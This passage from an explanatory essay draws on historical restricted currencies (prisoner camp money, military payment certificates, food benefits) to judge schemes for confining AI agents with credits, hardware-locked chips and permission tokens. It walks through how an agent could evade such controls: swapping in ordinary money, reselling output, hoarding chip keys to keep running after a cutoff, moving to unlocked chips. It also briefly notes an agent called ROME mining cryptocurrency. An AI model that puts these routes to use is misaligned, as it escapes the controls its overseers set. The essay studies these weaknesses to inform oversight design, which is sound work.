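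Prisoners used the fund's bookkeeping to hide coded messages. The officer who kept the accounts usually belonged to the team that wrote coded letters to British intelligence, and he recorded the messages as numbers in his account books. Accountants from different compounds also had official meetings, where they could pass coded messages hidden in their figures. A payment system for AI agents would have the same weakness if it let agents choose amounts or write payment references, because either could carry a message.

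### What camp money prevented

The American camps have the best-known escape figures. HistoryNet reports that the United States held nearly 400,000 German prisoners and recorded 2,222 individual escape attempts, about one for every 180 men. None of the escapers got back to Germany. We can't tell from these figures whether the canteen coupons helped prevent escapes, or by how much.

To get home, an escaper had to get past fences and armed guards, travel through a country where his accent might give him away, and cross an ocean. Some only wanted a few hours or days of freedom. The effect of the coupons can't be measured from the American totals, because they include no comparison with similar camps that paid prisoners in dollars. The totals also leave out anyone who gave up the idea of escaping because he had no money, which is the effect the captors wanted.

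Money mattered little to some of the twenty-five Germans who escaped from Papago Park, a camp in Arizona, on the night of 23 December 1944. It was the camp's largest breakout, and they crawled out through a tunnel 178 feet long. Working prisoners at the camp earned canteen credits, but the escape party had also obtained American currency. Prisoners cast fake Iron Crosses and other Nazi insignia from melted toothpaste tubes, scuffed them to look worn, and sold them to the guards. Most of the escapers planned to walk to Mexico at night and avoid trains and buses. Several gave themselves up within a day because they were cold, wet and hungry. Three others had built a folding boat to float down the Gila River, but the river was mostly mud.

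British prisoners in Germany also received camp money, and some of them got home. The scrip cannot explain the difference, since both groups had it. Sweden and Switzerland were within a few days' travel of many German camps, and escapers could plausibly pose as foreign workers, since Germany was full of them. The escape committee of the sergeants and warrant officers at Sagan studied why the Germans had recaptured its men and blamed inadequate papers above all. A lack of money may still have stopped others from setting out.

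There is nonetheless a reasonable case that camp money made escaping harder. Conscript Heroes' *Escapers from Germany*, a collection of successful escapes, finds that most took long preparation and usually depended on maps, civilian clothes, forged documents and local currency. Local currency would have been the easiest of these to get if prisoners had been paid in it. A second lieutenant with 72 real marks a month could have saved for his train fare without telling anyone. Instead he needed a parcel from London that the censors had missed, a buyer for his coffee, or the approval of a committee that had some marks to give him. Each of these took time and involved other people, and he could lose the money in a search.

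Philpot paid for a hotel room in Danzig because he was exhausted and thought another night outdoors would make him less efficient. Jürgen Wattenberg, the last Papago Park escaper still free, walked into Phoenix after a month in the desert with seventy-five cents. He spent most of it on a meal, slept in a chair in a hotel lobby, and wandered the streets until he asked a street cleaner for directions. The man noticed his accent and alerted a policeman. Wattenberg might have been caught anyway, but a few dollars for a room would have kept him off the streets that night.

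## Soldiers' certificates and food benefits: restricted money with measured losses

Nobody recorded how much value prisoners got past the limits on camp money, but officials tried to measure such losses for two other kinds of restricted money. In occupied Germany in 1945, American soldiers sold cigarettes and watches for marks and had the army change the marks into dollars. In one month, soldiers in Berlin sent home about three times their pay. In the United States, some recipients of food benefits illegally sell them for cash, and these sales account for about 2% of all benefits.

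### Dollars from the black market

American troops in Germany drew part of their pay in Allied Military Marks, notes that the United States had designed for the occupation. Germans could accept these notes too and used them alongside ordinary Reichsmarks, so the marks were not scrip. According to HistoryNet, the US government avoided dollars because it wanted Germany to bear the costs of the occupation and feared that dollars might reach Nazi agents in America. Soldiers could exchange marks for dollars at an army finance office, at ten marks to the dollar, but the army expected them to exchange only what was left of their pay.

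The Soviet Union, however, had insisted on printing its own supply of the marks, and in April 1944 the US Treasury gave it copies of the plates. In Berlin the Red Army gave its soldiers months or years of back pay in these notes but would not change them into roubles. Soviet soldiers therefore had to spend the money before they went home, and the Americans had most of what they wanted to buy.

According to a soldier's memoir published by the Marshall Foundation (2014), a carton of 200 cigarettes cost 50 cents at the post exchange (PX), the army's shop for its own troops. In Berlin each cigarette sold for ten marks, so a carton sold for 2,000 marks, which the finance office exchanged for $200. *The Black Market in Postwar Berlin* (Ruffner, 2002) gives a lower price of $100 a carton, 200 times what the soldier had paid.

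Ruffner reports that in July 1945 the army's finance office in Berlin paid out $1 million and soldiers sent home about $3 million. HistoryNet quotes figures for August, when the troops received $3,044,224 in pay and put $3,153,517 into money orders, war bonds and other savings. The savings exceeded their pay by only 3.6%, but soldiers also had living expenses. If they had spent a quarter of their pay in Berlin, about $870,000 of the August savings would have come from sources other than their pay.

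Finance officers usually paid because they could not tell which of a soldier's notes had come from his pay. The Soviet notes had a dash before the serial number, according to Time, but the army ignored it. The dash would have been weak evidence anyway, because it showed only who had printed a note, not how a soldier got it. He might have received a Soviet note as change from a barber.

When the army stopped converting marks, it held marks worth $250 million more than those it had issued, and Congress had provided no money to cover the excess. Ruffner gives an estimate of $300 million for the extra cost. A company that sells compute credits would lose money in the same way if it refunded credits without checking how many each customer had bought. The obvious remedy is to refund each customer no more than they paid in, and the army tried something very similar.

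### Limiting redemptions to recorded pay

*Time* reports that soldiers could cash unlimited marks until November 1945. The army's official history, *The First Year of the Occupation* (Office of the Chief Historian, European Command, 1947), says an earlier rule limited what anyone could send home each month to that month's pay and allowances plus 10%. The rule had little chance to work because headquarters in Europe lifted all restrictions for October, so that men about to leave could send their savings home before a stricter system began. The War Department disagreed, but its objection arrived after the order had taken effect.

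A stricter system, the Currency Exchange Control Book, came into use on 10 November 1945. Clerks used the book to keep a running balance for each soldier, whereas a monthly limit takes no account of what he has already spent. If a soldier drew $60 of his pay as 600 marks, a clerk entered 600 marks in the book. If the soldier then sent $40 home, the clerk deducted 400 marks, and the soldier could convert only another 200, even if he had thousands in cash.

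Army finance officials almost immediately spotted a way around this. A soldier could send all his pay home and live on marks from the black market. The amount he sent would match his recorded pay, but he could send that much only because the marks covered his expenses. The army then had clerks also deduct his purchases at official shops and messes, at first those over $10 and later those over $5. The deductions didn't cover what he bought from Germans.

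The book was also easy to abuse. It was a single sheet folded in two, too flimsy to carry, so company offices kept most of them. Clerks authenticated entries with their initials, which a soldier could easily forge. Many people had two, three or even four books, and some officers approved grossly excessive opening balances without question. Two months after the book appeared, headquarters was planning a sturdier version with serial numbers and room for full signatures, but it was never used.

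Enforcement was half-hearted too. HistoryNet reports that many commanders were reluctant to impose currency controls while sending their experienced men home, and that inexperienced junior officers handled most of the exchanges. Lieutenant General Lucian Truscott later told the Senate that soldiers saw no reason not to sell their own belongings at a profit when people at home had profited from the war.

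The book seemed to work for a short time. According to the Office of the Chief Historian, European Command, the amount that troops sent home and spent in official installations exceeded their pay in October and November, then fell back into balance with it in December and January. The amount rose again over the next five months, and by June 1946 it was more than twice their pay.

The forged and duplicate books probably explain part of this, and so do the other things soldiers could buy from the army with marks. Some bought sheets of postage stamps at military post offices and sent them to relatives, who returned them to American post offices for cash. Others bought jewellery they could resell at home, or paid for telegrams and telephone calls. The army then had to give the telegraph companies dollars for the marks those companies had accepted. A compute provider would have the same problem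 if it capped refunds but let customers buy gift cards with credits.

In August 1946 the army's command in Berlin began requiring a coupon along with cash for purchases at official installations. Clerks deducted the coupons from a soldier's control book, so soldiers could no longer buy anything there with black-market marks alone. This worked fairly well because the command controlled every American installation within reach. Results were poorer in another city, where soldiers could go to nearby installations that did not require coupons. Counting the coupons also took almost as much work as counting the cash, which ruled out using the system across Germany.

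### Military payment certificates

The army's lasting solution was to stop accepting marks. In September 1946 it began paying its troops in military payment certificates, scrip that they could spend at any army installation. A soldier could change certificates into marks to spend in a German shop, but he could never change marks into certificates. The army had first tried a similar arrangement in Japan, where it paid troops in a special military yen.

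Camp money stopped prisoners from getting the currency used outside the camp. The certificates let soldiers have as much German currency as they could afford, but stopped them from turning it into dollars. Finance officers refused all marks, so they no longer had to guess where a soldier's marks had come from. This required much less record-keeping than the control books and left fewer decisions to junior officers.

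The changeover was riskier, because the army had to exchange the marks that soldiers already held. If soldiers had known the date, they could have bought cheap marks beforehand and exchanged them along with their pay. The British army announced its own scrip two months ahead, but it limited each man's exchange to his most recent week's pay. The American limit was the balance in a soldier's control book, which could be much larger.

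Just before the changeover, American officials therefore compared soldiers' books with their cash. If a soldier's book showed 2,000 marks but he had only 500, they removed the other 1,500 from his balance. Otherwise he could have spent his pay on a camera and then filled the gap with marks from the black market. The date stayed top secret until 12 September. The next day the army closed all its official installations for three days and began the exchange. Soldiers handed in about $59 million.

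The certificates appear to have worked far better than the control books. According to HistoryNet, the army had solved the problem by the time of the Senate hearings in June 1947. The evidence is less complete than for the earlier failures, because the official history compares pay and spending only through June 1946. Still, the largest source of the loss was gone once finance offices refused marks.

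Soldiers could still sell cigarettes for marks and use the marks to buy cameras. They could also pay Germans in certificates, which the Germans could pass to other soldiers to spend at the PX. Army headquarters asked in September 1946 for a law against Germans possessing certificates, but the law did not come until January 1947, and the Soviet representative in Berlin opposed a similar rule for the city.

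An issuer can deal with such stray notes by holding another surprise exchange, replacing all its certificates with a new design on a day that only a few officials know in advance. Anyone not entitled to hold the old certificates must then quickly find a soldier willing to exchange them, or they become worthless. This hurts large hoarders most, because a soldier with an unusually thick bundle would attract questions. The trade can still start again with the new notes. According to Certified Collectibles Group's *Counteracting Black Markets Through Currency Control*, the United States used payment certificates again in Korea and in Vietnam, where it was also trying to control a black market.

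A compute provider can do the same thing in seconds by cancelling an API key and issuing another. Anyone who has copied the old key loses access at once. But if the customer's own agent gave the key away, the agent will receive the new key and can give that away too.

### Selling food benefits for cash

The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP, is a much larger system of restricted money. It issued just over $60 billion to about 40 million people in the 2018 fiscal year. Each household receives a monthly amount on an electronic card and can spend it only on groceries at shops the government has authorised. Alcohol, tobacco and pet food do not qualify.

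Selling these benefits, known as trafficking, usually requires a shopkeeper's help. In a hypothetical sale at a 50% discount, the shopkeeper charges $100 to a customer's card, gives her $50 in cash instead of groceries, and collects $100 from the government. The customer loses half the value of her benefits but gets cash she can spend on rent or anything else, and the shopkeeper makes $50. The government pays no more than it would have paid for food, so its accounts still balance. In Germany, by contrast, the surplus marks showed up in the army's own accounts.

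The latest official estimate of trafficking in food benefits covers 2015 to 2017. Wilson (2021), in *The Extent of Trafficking in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, a study for the US Department of Agriculture, put it at $1.3 billion a year, or 2.0% of benefits. Under a narrower definition, which excluded shops that the department had disqualified for other reasons or later cleared, the estimate was $1.0 billion, or 1.6%. The Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, which includes payment error data up to 2023, still lists the 2015 to 2017 estimate as the most recent.

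The figures are fairly uncertain because nobody can observe most of the sales. Wilson started with shops that investigators had visited undercover or had picked out from suspicious card records. These shops are more likely than others to be cheating, so he gave more weight to the kinds of shop that investigators rarely examined, such as supermarkets. Some bias remains because investigators examine a shop of any kind only if something about it seems wrong. They also miss some trafficking, but Wilson judges that on balance the method tends to overestimate it.

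GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, is less confident. It examined the previous official estimate, of $1 billion a year, and concluded that the true amount could be anywhere from $960 million to $4.7 billion. The dispute has continued. In December 2025, Sentinel Colorado carried an Associated Press report that the Trump administration regarded fraud in the programme as a major problem, while some researchers doubted its scale and little public data existed to settle the matter. (Fraud in this wider sense includes more than trafficking.)

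There is much less doubt about where trafficking happens. Small shops took about 15% of all benefits but accounted for more than 95% of the trafficking. Those proportions imply that households sold between 10% and 13% of the benefits that went through small shops. At shops owned by publicly traded companies, which include many of the big chains, the figure was 0.1% or zero. A cashier at a large chain has little to gain from a false sale because the government's payment goes to the company, whereas the owner of a small shop keeps it.

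This makes the list of authorised sellers the most important part of the restriction. The government could probably prevent most trafficking by authorising only large chains, but many honest customers of small shops would then have to travel further. Wilson estimates that about 13% or 14% of authorised shops engaged in trafficking, and most small shops did not.

Electronic records seem to have reduced trafficking. As cards replaced paper food stamps and gave investigators a record of every purchase, estimated trafficking fell from $811 million a year in 1993 to $241 million a year between 2002 and 2005. The size of the fall is uncertain because the estimation method changed. The amount has since risen, mostly because the programme has grown.

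The law also forbids households to buy food with their benefits in order to resell it, or to buy bottled drinks, pour them away and return the bottles for the deposit. Card records can't reveal either scheme, because the benefits are turned into cash after an apparently proper purchase. The official estimate is based on investigations of shops, so it would miss most of these schemes too. An AI agent might similarly spend its credit on approved model calls and then sell the text.

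### How food benefits free other money

A household can also use food benefits to free up cash for other things without selling the benefits or breaking any rule. A household that spends $300 a month on food and then receives $200 a month in benefits can buy the same groceries with the benefits and $100 of its own money. This leaves it with $200 in cash each month for petrol, rent or cigarettes.

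In general, let *y* be a household's income, *b* its benefits and *f* its spending on food. If *f* is larger than *b*, the household pays *f* − *b* in cash for food and has *y* − (*f* − *b*) left for everything else. If the government gave it *b* in cash instead, it would have *y* + *b* − *f* left, which is the same amount. With an income of $2,000, the household in the example has $1,900 left for other things in both cases.

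The restriction therefore matters only to a household that wants to spend less on food than it receives in benefits. If this household wanted only $150 worth of food, it would have $50 left on its card that it couldn't spend on anything else. But 84% of recipients spend at least as much on food at home as they receive in benefits, according to research cited in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* (Hastings and Shapiro, 2018).

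Standard economic theory predicts that most recipients will treat a dollar of benefits like a dollar of cash. Poor American households spend at most about 10 cents of an extra dollar of cash on food, so food benefits should mostly increase spending on other things. Hastings and Shapiro tested this prediction with a large grocery chain's records of purchases by 486,570 households in five states between February 2006 and December 2012. The chain tracked customers through loyalty cards and recorded how they paid.

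A simple comparison of households with and without benefits would have been misleading, because people usually apply when they have lost income or had a child, and either could change what they spend on food. Hastings and Shapiro approached the problem in three ways:

- They followed households that had used no benefits at the chain for at least six months and then used them in each of the next six. Spending on eligible food rose by about $110 a month when the benefits began, which was a little more than half the value of the benefits.
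- They looked at households leaving the programme. Many leave after a multiple of six months, because that is when they have to prove again that they qualify, so the timing often has little to do with any sudden change in their lives.
- They used two increases in benefits, in October 2008 and April 2009, which Congress had decided on and individual households had not.

All three methods gave similar estimates, with an extra dollar of benefits raising food spending by 50 to 60 cents. To measure the effect of cash, Hastings and Shapiro used changes in the price of petrol, which the chain also sold. When petrol prices rose, households receiving benefits had less cash left for other things, but their food spending barely changed. A dollar of cash changed food spending by at most 10 cents.

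The table applies these results to the household that was already spending $300 a month on food.

| Response to $200 in benefits | Total food spending | Own cash spent on food | Own cash freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the same food as before | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| Treats benefits like cash (10 cents per dollar goes to food) | $320 | $120 | $180 |
| Responds as Hastings and Shapiro found (50 to 60 cents) | $400 to $420 | $200 to $220 | $80 to $100 |

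The most likely explanation is mental accounting, the habit of reserving money from different sources for different purposes. When Hastings and Shapiro interviewed people at a food pantry, many said they would use extra benefits differently from extra cash. Shopping records also support this explanation. After households began receiving benefits, they used fewer coupons and bought fewer of the chain's cheaper own-brand goods, but only among products that the benefits could pay for. If they had treated the benefits like any other income, they should also have become less careful about the price of products the benefits couldn't buy, such as soap.

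The study's main weakness is that it covers regular customers of a single chain, who lived in somewhat richer neighbourhoods than average. Some of the apparent increase in food spending could have come from households moving their shopping to the chain. Hastings and Shapiro checked this against national surveys and found that receiving benefits had little effect on where people shopped. The third method is also less exposed to this problem because it relies on changes in the amount of benefits rather than their start or end.

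Some other studies have found smaller effects. Hoynes and Schanzenbach studied the introduction of food stamps and estimated an increase of 16 to 32 cents per dollar, but their estimates were too uncertain to rule out that stamps worked just like cash. Bruich studied a 2013 benefit cut and found 30 cents, while a randomised trial of summer food benefits for children found 58 cents. Hastings and Shapiro's result deserves the most weight because they had far more data than most of these studies and a much smaller margin of error.

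Even on their estimate, 40 to 50 cents of each benefit dollar frees cash for other uses. If that holds for the whole programme, this lawful substitution moves at least twenty times as much money as trafficking does. People can therefore break a restriction very rarely and still change what they buy only moderately because of it.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent with more than one source of funds. Suppose a company gives its repair agent $300 of ordinary money, and the agent plans to spend all of it on calls to a coding model. The company then adds a $200 credit that pays only for those calls. The agent can now make the same calls and spend $200 of the ordinary money on rented processors. The provider's records would still show that the agent spent the whole credit on permitted calls.

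Mental accounting makes food benefits more effective than the theory predicts, but a company should not count on a similar effect in an agent, especially one told to make the best use of its budget. The credit reliably restricts the agent only if the agent has no ordinary money, or none that it would have spent on the same thing. Captors met this condition by confiscating prisoners' cash before issuing camp money.

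### Purpose-bound money in Singapore

Singapore's purpose-bound money has rules much like those on food benefits, but a software wrapper checks them before releasing ordinary money to a shop. Automatic checks would prevent some of the mistakes that ruined the army's control books, since no clerk has to add up a balance or recognise a colleague's initials. But the software can't check whether the shop handed over any goods. A listed shopkeeper could accept $100 of purpose-bound money and give the customer $50 in cash, as some American shopkeepers do with food benefits. The issuer would have to look for suspicious patterns in the payments, send investigators or choose its shops more carefully.

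Substitution would be harder still to prevent. If a student already spends $300 a term on books, a $200 grant that pays only for books frees $200 of the student's own money to spend on other things. And if a shopping mall voucher is transferable, the holder can sell it for nearly full price to anyone who already planned to shop there, without needing a dishonest shopkeeper.

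## Internal currencies for computer time, from a 1968 auction to AI agents

In the 1960s, people who wanted time on Harvard University's PDP-1 computer bid for it in an internal currency called yen. The auction was a futures market, in which users bought time before they needed it. Ivan Sutherland described the auction in 1968, and *Online Mechanism and Virtual Currency Design for Distributed Systems* (Ng, 2011) calls it perhaps the earliest use of a market to share out computing resources.

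According to *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control*, users with more important projects received more yen, and users gradually learned how to bid. Suppose one user had 40 yen and another had 10. The first could outbid the second for any hour, but if the first bid all 40 yen on Monday morning, the second might get Tuesday afternoon for a single yen. Whoever ran the computer only had to rank the projects, and the users worked out the timetable by bidding.

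Spent yen eventually came back to the user. Ng reports that they inspired a later currency, Cereus, with a different recharging rule. A Cereus credit returns to its user a fixed time after he bids it. The slides in *Self-Recharging Virtual Currency* explain how this delay affects saving. Suppose a user has 100 credits. If they return after a day, he can spend 100 every day and gains nothing by saving. If they return after 30 days and he spends them all at once, he can't bid again for 30 days, so he has to plan much as he would with ordinary money. Either way, he can't hoard credits, because he never has more than 100.

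Credits that recharge would suit an issuer who feared that an agent would save up for one large unauthorised job, but they would do less than prepaid credits to prevent resale. An agent that sold the use of a prepaid credit would have one fewer, while an agent whose credits recharged daily could make the same sale again the next day.

### A closed currency in daily use

The best record of how people behave with such a currency comes from Intel's research laboratory in Berkeley. The laboratory had mounted 148 small wireless computers in its ceiling, most of them with sensors, and several research groups wanted to run experiments on them. From December 2004, the groups could get access only by bidding virtual currency in an auction and winning. *Mirage* (Chun, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) describes the auction in detail.

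Users could not earn this currency. Most projects started with 1,000 units, and two that involved the laboratory's own researchers started with 2,000. Winning bidders paid a central bank, which shared the takings among all projects in fixed proportions, so a project that stayed out of the auction at busy times built up savings. The bank also taxed any balance above the project's starting amount and shared out the proceeds.

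Chun and colleagues added the tax because a few users of a shared system often do most of the computing while others do none for long periods. Without a tax, the inactive projects would end up with most of the currency, and the busy ones would be short of it even when the machines were idle. At Berkeley, four of the 18 projects used more than 75% of the machine time in the first four months, and seven used none.

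A firewall enforced the auction's results by blocking everyone from the machines by default and opening a connection only to the winning project, for the hours it had bought. The firewall controlled who used the machines and when, but not what programs they ran.

Shortly before a conference deadline in April 2005, one user found a way to beat high bids for long periods with low bids for shorter ones. The operators responded on 30 March by hiding current bids. He soon found another loophole, which came from the software ranking bids by price per machine per hour.

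In a simplified example of the second trick, a rival bids 970 units for an hour on all 97 machines of one type, or 10 units each. The user bids 20 units for a single machine and 1 unit for the other 96 together. The software fills the request with the highest price per machine first, so the user gets the single machine. That leaves only 96, so the rival's bid for 97 fails. The user then gets the rest for 1 unit, paying 21 units in total for the machines his rival had bid 970 for.

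He got far more machine time per unit of currency than the operators had expected, without needing to transfer the currency or convert it into money. A limit on credits firmly limits computing power only if the price is fixed, as when a provider charges a set rate per million tokens. An AI agent bidding in an auction could test such tricks much faster than a researcher with a deadline. Chun and colleagues found that users tried hardest to cheat when demand was heaviest.

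They concluded that the auction should be strategyproof, meaning that no user can gain by bidding dishonestly. Ng later designed an auction with this property for the value and size of bids. However, the proof assumes that bidders have no budget limits, and a fixed allotment of scrip is a budget limit. Ng argues that the design still removes some reasons to lie, such as the incentive to exaggerate how many machines a job needs.

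Large organisations have tried similar markets on a much bigger scale. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* describes a pilot at Google in which engineering teams bid for computing resources in periodic auctions. In preliminary experiments, teams made their services easier to move between clusters of machines, and the company made better use of its equipment. *Quota Marketplace* (2026) describes a system in which teams bid credits for the resources to train machine-learning models. The system caps bids so that teams cannot hoard credits and later flood the market with them. Hoarding was also a concern at Berkeley, but it hardly mattered for camp notes, because a prisoner could not use his savings to crowd others out of a scarce machine.

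### Programs that pay each other

In these systems, people or teams held the currency. In 1988, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed giving it to the programs themselves. *Markets and Computation* describes their "agoric" systems, named after the Greek marketplace, in which prices would coordinate many separate programs. A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, applies the idea to processors and storage.

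Most programs need only part of a processor's time, so Miller and Drexler expected them to rent it by auction. Programs would also rent storage, and could choose between the two according to price. Suppose a program needs the result of a calculation once a day. If storing the result costs 3 units a day and repeating the calculation costs 2, the program should delete the result and recalculate it each day until price changes make storage the cheaper option. The program can make this choice from prices alone, so a central scheduler needs no information about the calculation.

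Miller and Drexler also explained that if the programs pay in real money and anyone can add machines, the average price of processor time inside the system should stay close to the cost of adding processors from outside. If programs were paying $5 for an hour of processing that cost a machine's owner $2.80 to supply, the owner could make $2.20 an hour by connecting another machine. Owners would keep adding machines until the price fell.

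Nobody could use yen, by contrast, to buy a second computer, however high the bids on the PDP-1 rose. The university could still decide to buy one in response to high bids, and the Google pilot used its prices to plan purchases, but somebody had to make that decision and find ordinary money for it. Preventing a currency from being spent outside the system therefore has a drawback even when it works perfectly, because shortages inside no longer attract supply from outside.

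An agent that paid in real money could draw new processors into the system just by bidding more, whereas one that paid in scrip could only take computer time from other users. For somebody trying to confine an agent, this limit may be acceptable or even welcome.

### A currency for agents only

Miller and Drexler's programs resemble the agents in *Virtual Agent Economies*, the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. It sorts agent economies into four types by whether somebody planned them and how permeable they are.

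| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Early proposals for AI "sandboxes", or controlled environments | A closed economy for safe experiments |
| Emergent | Agents simply trade in the human economy | Agents and people find it hard in practice to trade with each other |

They expect an economy of AI agents to arise unplanned, with few barriers between it and the human economy, unless somebody acts to prevent it. They worry mainly about speed. Automated trading is thought to have set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices, and AI agents could make thousands of decisions before a person noticed anything wrong. They therefore propose a separate currency.

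In one of their examples, two personal AI assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for different users. One user cares less about the booking, so her agent gives way and the other agent pays it some agent currency. Her agent can later spend that currency on a request she cares about more.

The arrangement works only if agents can transfer the currency and spend it on many different things. The proposal therefore relies mainly on limiting conversion, one of the three limits an issuer can put on scrip. This might contain a financial crash, but it would not confine an agent to its task. Tomašev and colleagues list computing power, private datasets and specialised tools among the things agents might bid for. An agent intent on gathering resources could acquire all of these without using dollars.

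Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving every user's agent the same initial amount of currency, following the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of a fair auction, which should end with nobody preferring another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. They acknowledge that equal budgets might not lead to fair results, because more capable agents may bid more effectively. The Berkeley user's success supports this concern, because he had found a better strategy and did not need a bigger budget.

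Agents would also earn currency by doing work for one another, so the amount in circulation matters. Ng summarises research by Kash and colleagues on this kind of scrip, in which each participant works until its balance reaches some threshold. Suppose ten agents each stop working once they have 5 credits. If the issuer puts 30 credits into circulation, some agents are always below 5 and willing to work. If it issues 50 and they are evenly spread, every agent has enough and nobody will accept a job. Kash and colleagues call this a monetary crash, and it could happen in an agent economy without any outside shock.

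### Who controls the boundary

Tomašev and colleagues rule out sealing agent currency off completely from ordinary money, partly because agents will deal with people and businesses that want ordinary money. Under their supervised exchange, owners could swap ordinary money for an agent's computing budget, or agent currency for a budget to act in the real world.

Converting dollars into agent currency carries different risks from converting it back. A company that converts $50 into agent currency gives its agent more to spend inside the system, while an agent that converts its currency into $50 can buy things outside it. An issuer concerned about agents gathering power could freely allow conversion into agent currency and restrict conversion out of it, much as the US Army let soldiers change payment certificates into marks but never marks into certificates.

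Human overseers would have trouble deciding which requests to approve. An agent might make 10,000 small trades in a morning and then ask to convert the proceeds. An overseer could check the final amount but not every trade behind it, much as army finance officers in Berlin couldn't tell how a soldier had got his marks. Software could trace the trades, since each would leave a record, but somebody would still have to decide which kinds of income were legitimate.

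Permeability is also a collective problem, because it depends on many people who each have a reason to let a little more through. A hotel that accepts agent currency directly gains customers, while the small added risk that a crash among agents will spread falls mostly on others. Other hotels have the same incentive, and one that refuses loses bookings while barely tightening the boundary. Tomašev and colleagues think this difficulty of coordination makes a well-insulated economy hard to build and a permeable one the likely default.

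Online games offer some evidence for this. Ng notes that their operators typically forbid players to trade virtual currency among themselves, but that outside companies have arranged such trades anyway. They did so even though a game's operator has about as much technical power over its currency as a compute provider has over credits. There was probably less demand for such trading in the Berkeley currency because few people had a use for sensors in a laboratory ceiling.

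A shock could also cross the boundary without anyone exchanging currency. Tomašev and colleagues point out that insulation depends partly on the share of economic activity that takes place among agents. If agents arranged most of a country's deliveries and their currency collapsed, shops could run out of goods even if no shopkeeper held any of it. Limits on conversion contain financial losses better than they contain the loss of a service that people rely on.

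### Chips that stop without credits

A compute provider enforces its limits on its own servers. *Crypto-fed Computation*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, proposes building the limits into the processor itself. A chip for training or running AI models would need a steady supply of digital credits from a controller, such as a company's security team or a government agency. Without them, it would slow down or stop. The post describes three ways to make a chip depend on credits.

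In the first, the chip has a wallet of digital coins on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. To perform a certain number of operations, the chip must "burn" some coins by sending them to an address from which nobody can recover them. The controller tops up the wallet, and anyone can follow the chip's computing use on the ledger. The difficulty is making sure that the chip really burned the coins. Someone might intercept the transaction and send back a false confirmation, which would let the chip run without burning any.

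In the second scheme, the chip sends a request to perform a certain number of operations, and a separate hardware controller grants or refuses it. Each device signs its messages with a secret key that never leaves the device, so the other can check who sent them. One controller could serve many chips, but each chip would need fairly complex communication software, and the designers would have to prove that nobody could tamper with it.

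The third is the simplest for the chip. It relies on a hash function, which turns any input into a string of fixed length and which nobody can practically reverse. Before making the chip, the manufacturer picks a text *s* and many random numbers *k*₁, *k*₂, …, *k*ₙ as keys. It calculates a hash *h*ᵢ = *H*(*s*, *k*ᵢ) for each key and builds *s* and the hashes into the chip, but keeps the keys secret. When the controller later supplies a key, the chip calculates its hash. If the result matches a stored hash, the chip performs a set number of operations and permanently erases that hash so that nobody can use the key again.

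If each of *n* keys unlocks *q* operations, the chip can perform at most *nq* operations in its lifetime. If each key unlocks an hour of work, a chip would need 43,800 hashes, one per key, to run continuously for five years. At 32 bytes each, the hashes would take up about 1.4 megabytes.

| Scheme | What unlocks the chip | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Burnt coins | Proof that the chip has destroyed some of its coins | Someone could fake the proof |
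| Signed messages | Permission from a hardware controller | Someone could tamper with the chip's communication software |
| Single-use keys | A secret number that matches a hash in the chip | Someone could steal the unused keys |

The schemes also differ in how easily credits can move. If the manufacturer gives every chip its own text and keys, a key for one chip is useless on another. Coins could move between chips' wallets unless the hardware let each chip only burn them. The proposal suggests that people might trade the coins, but its author later wrote in a comment that trading was not at all important to the idea. A market in the coins would be a drawback if the aim is to confine an agent.

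### A limit on quantity

Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and each key unlocks 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, enough for an hour at full speed. A company expects its agent, using a model running on this chip, to need ten hours to repair some software, so the controller supplies ten keys. The agent finishes in six hours and has four keys left.

With those four keys, the agent can perform another 1.44 × 10¹⁹ operations of any kind. It could test the repair again, run a different model, or mine cryptocurrency, as ROME did with processors it already had. At the March 2026 price of an H100, four hours of processing would be worth $11.20. The agent could also have skipped the repair and used all ten hours for something else, and in all these cases the chip would have counted the operations correctly.

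The limit on quantity is still useful because the agent can't get more than ten hours from this chip, whatever it does, and a large unauthorised project might need thousands. The lock would do much less to prevent a small diversion of computer time within a legitimate budget.

According to the proposal, the controller could require other information in each request, provided that nobody could fake it. A chip might, for example, have to identify the program it was about to run. This would work fairly well for a program with one narrow function, but not for a coding model, which can write almost any program. The services the agent uses would have to enforce any limit on what the compute is for, perhaps through permission tokens that also carry a budget.

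### Saved credits and unlocked chips

The proposal's author recognises that a chip could request more credits than it needs and save the rest. Saving credits would undermine the off-switch, one of the main reasons for building such a chip. If each of 1,000 chips in a data centre had four spare hourly keys, the whole centre could run for four hours after the controller cut it off. Saving credits would also make monitoring less reliable, because the controller would see when the chips received credits but not when they used them.

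The author thinks this problem can be solved but does not say how. The controller could release each key only after the chip reported using the previous one. The centre could then run for at most an hour after being cut off, or a minute if each key covered only a minute. But if keys covered very short periods, a brief network failure would stop legitimate work. Under the proposal, a chip without credits could continue at a low speed, which would limit the disruption. Keys could also have an expiry date, but the chip would then need a clock that nobody could turn back.

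A harder problem is that other chips would have no lock, and the author concedes that anyone who wanted to avoid control could use those unless strong laws forbade them. Persuading even one maker of the most advanced chips to add the lock would be difficult, because there are only a few such companies and buyers have little reason to choose a chip that costs more and lets somebody else switch it off. A government could require locks on exported chips or on chips it had helped pay for, or a charity could offer cheap computing to users who accepted the locks.

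The proposal has no prototype. Its author disclaims expertise in this kind of design and asks whether some technical flaw would rule it out. One reader pointed to existing research on "k-time programs", which cryptography limits to a fixed number of runs. Another suggested that chips could report unusually dense clusters of hot, busy hardware, which might expose secret AI projects without monitoring ordinary users.

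The author replied that the locks would mostly go into large, known clusters, as an independent check on their use and a safeguard if other controls failed. This is more modest than trying to control all computing power, and it suits a company running agents on its own machines. An agent in such a cluster could switch to an unlocked chip only if it had ordinary money to rent one or had obtained somebody else's login.

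## Spending limits passed from one AI agent to another

Locked chips only count operations. Several designs from 2026 use permission tokens, which are signed digital records of what their holder may do, so that services can check what an agent is asking for. (These are unrelated to the text tokens that providers use to price model use.) A permission token can also carry a spending limit, which is fairly easy to enforce for one agent but much harder once that agent gives work to others.

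### Narrower permissions for each subtask

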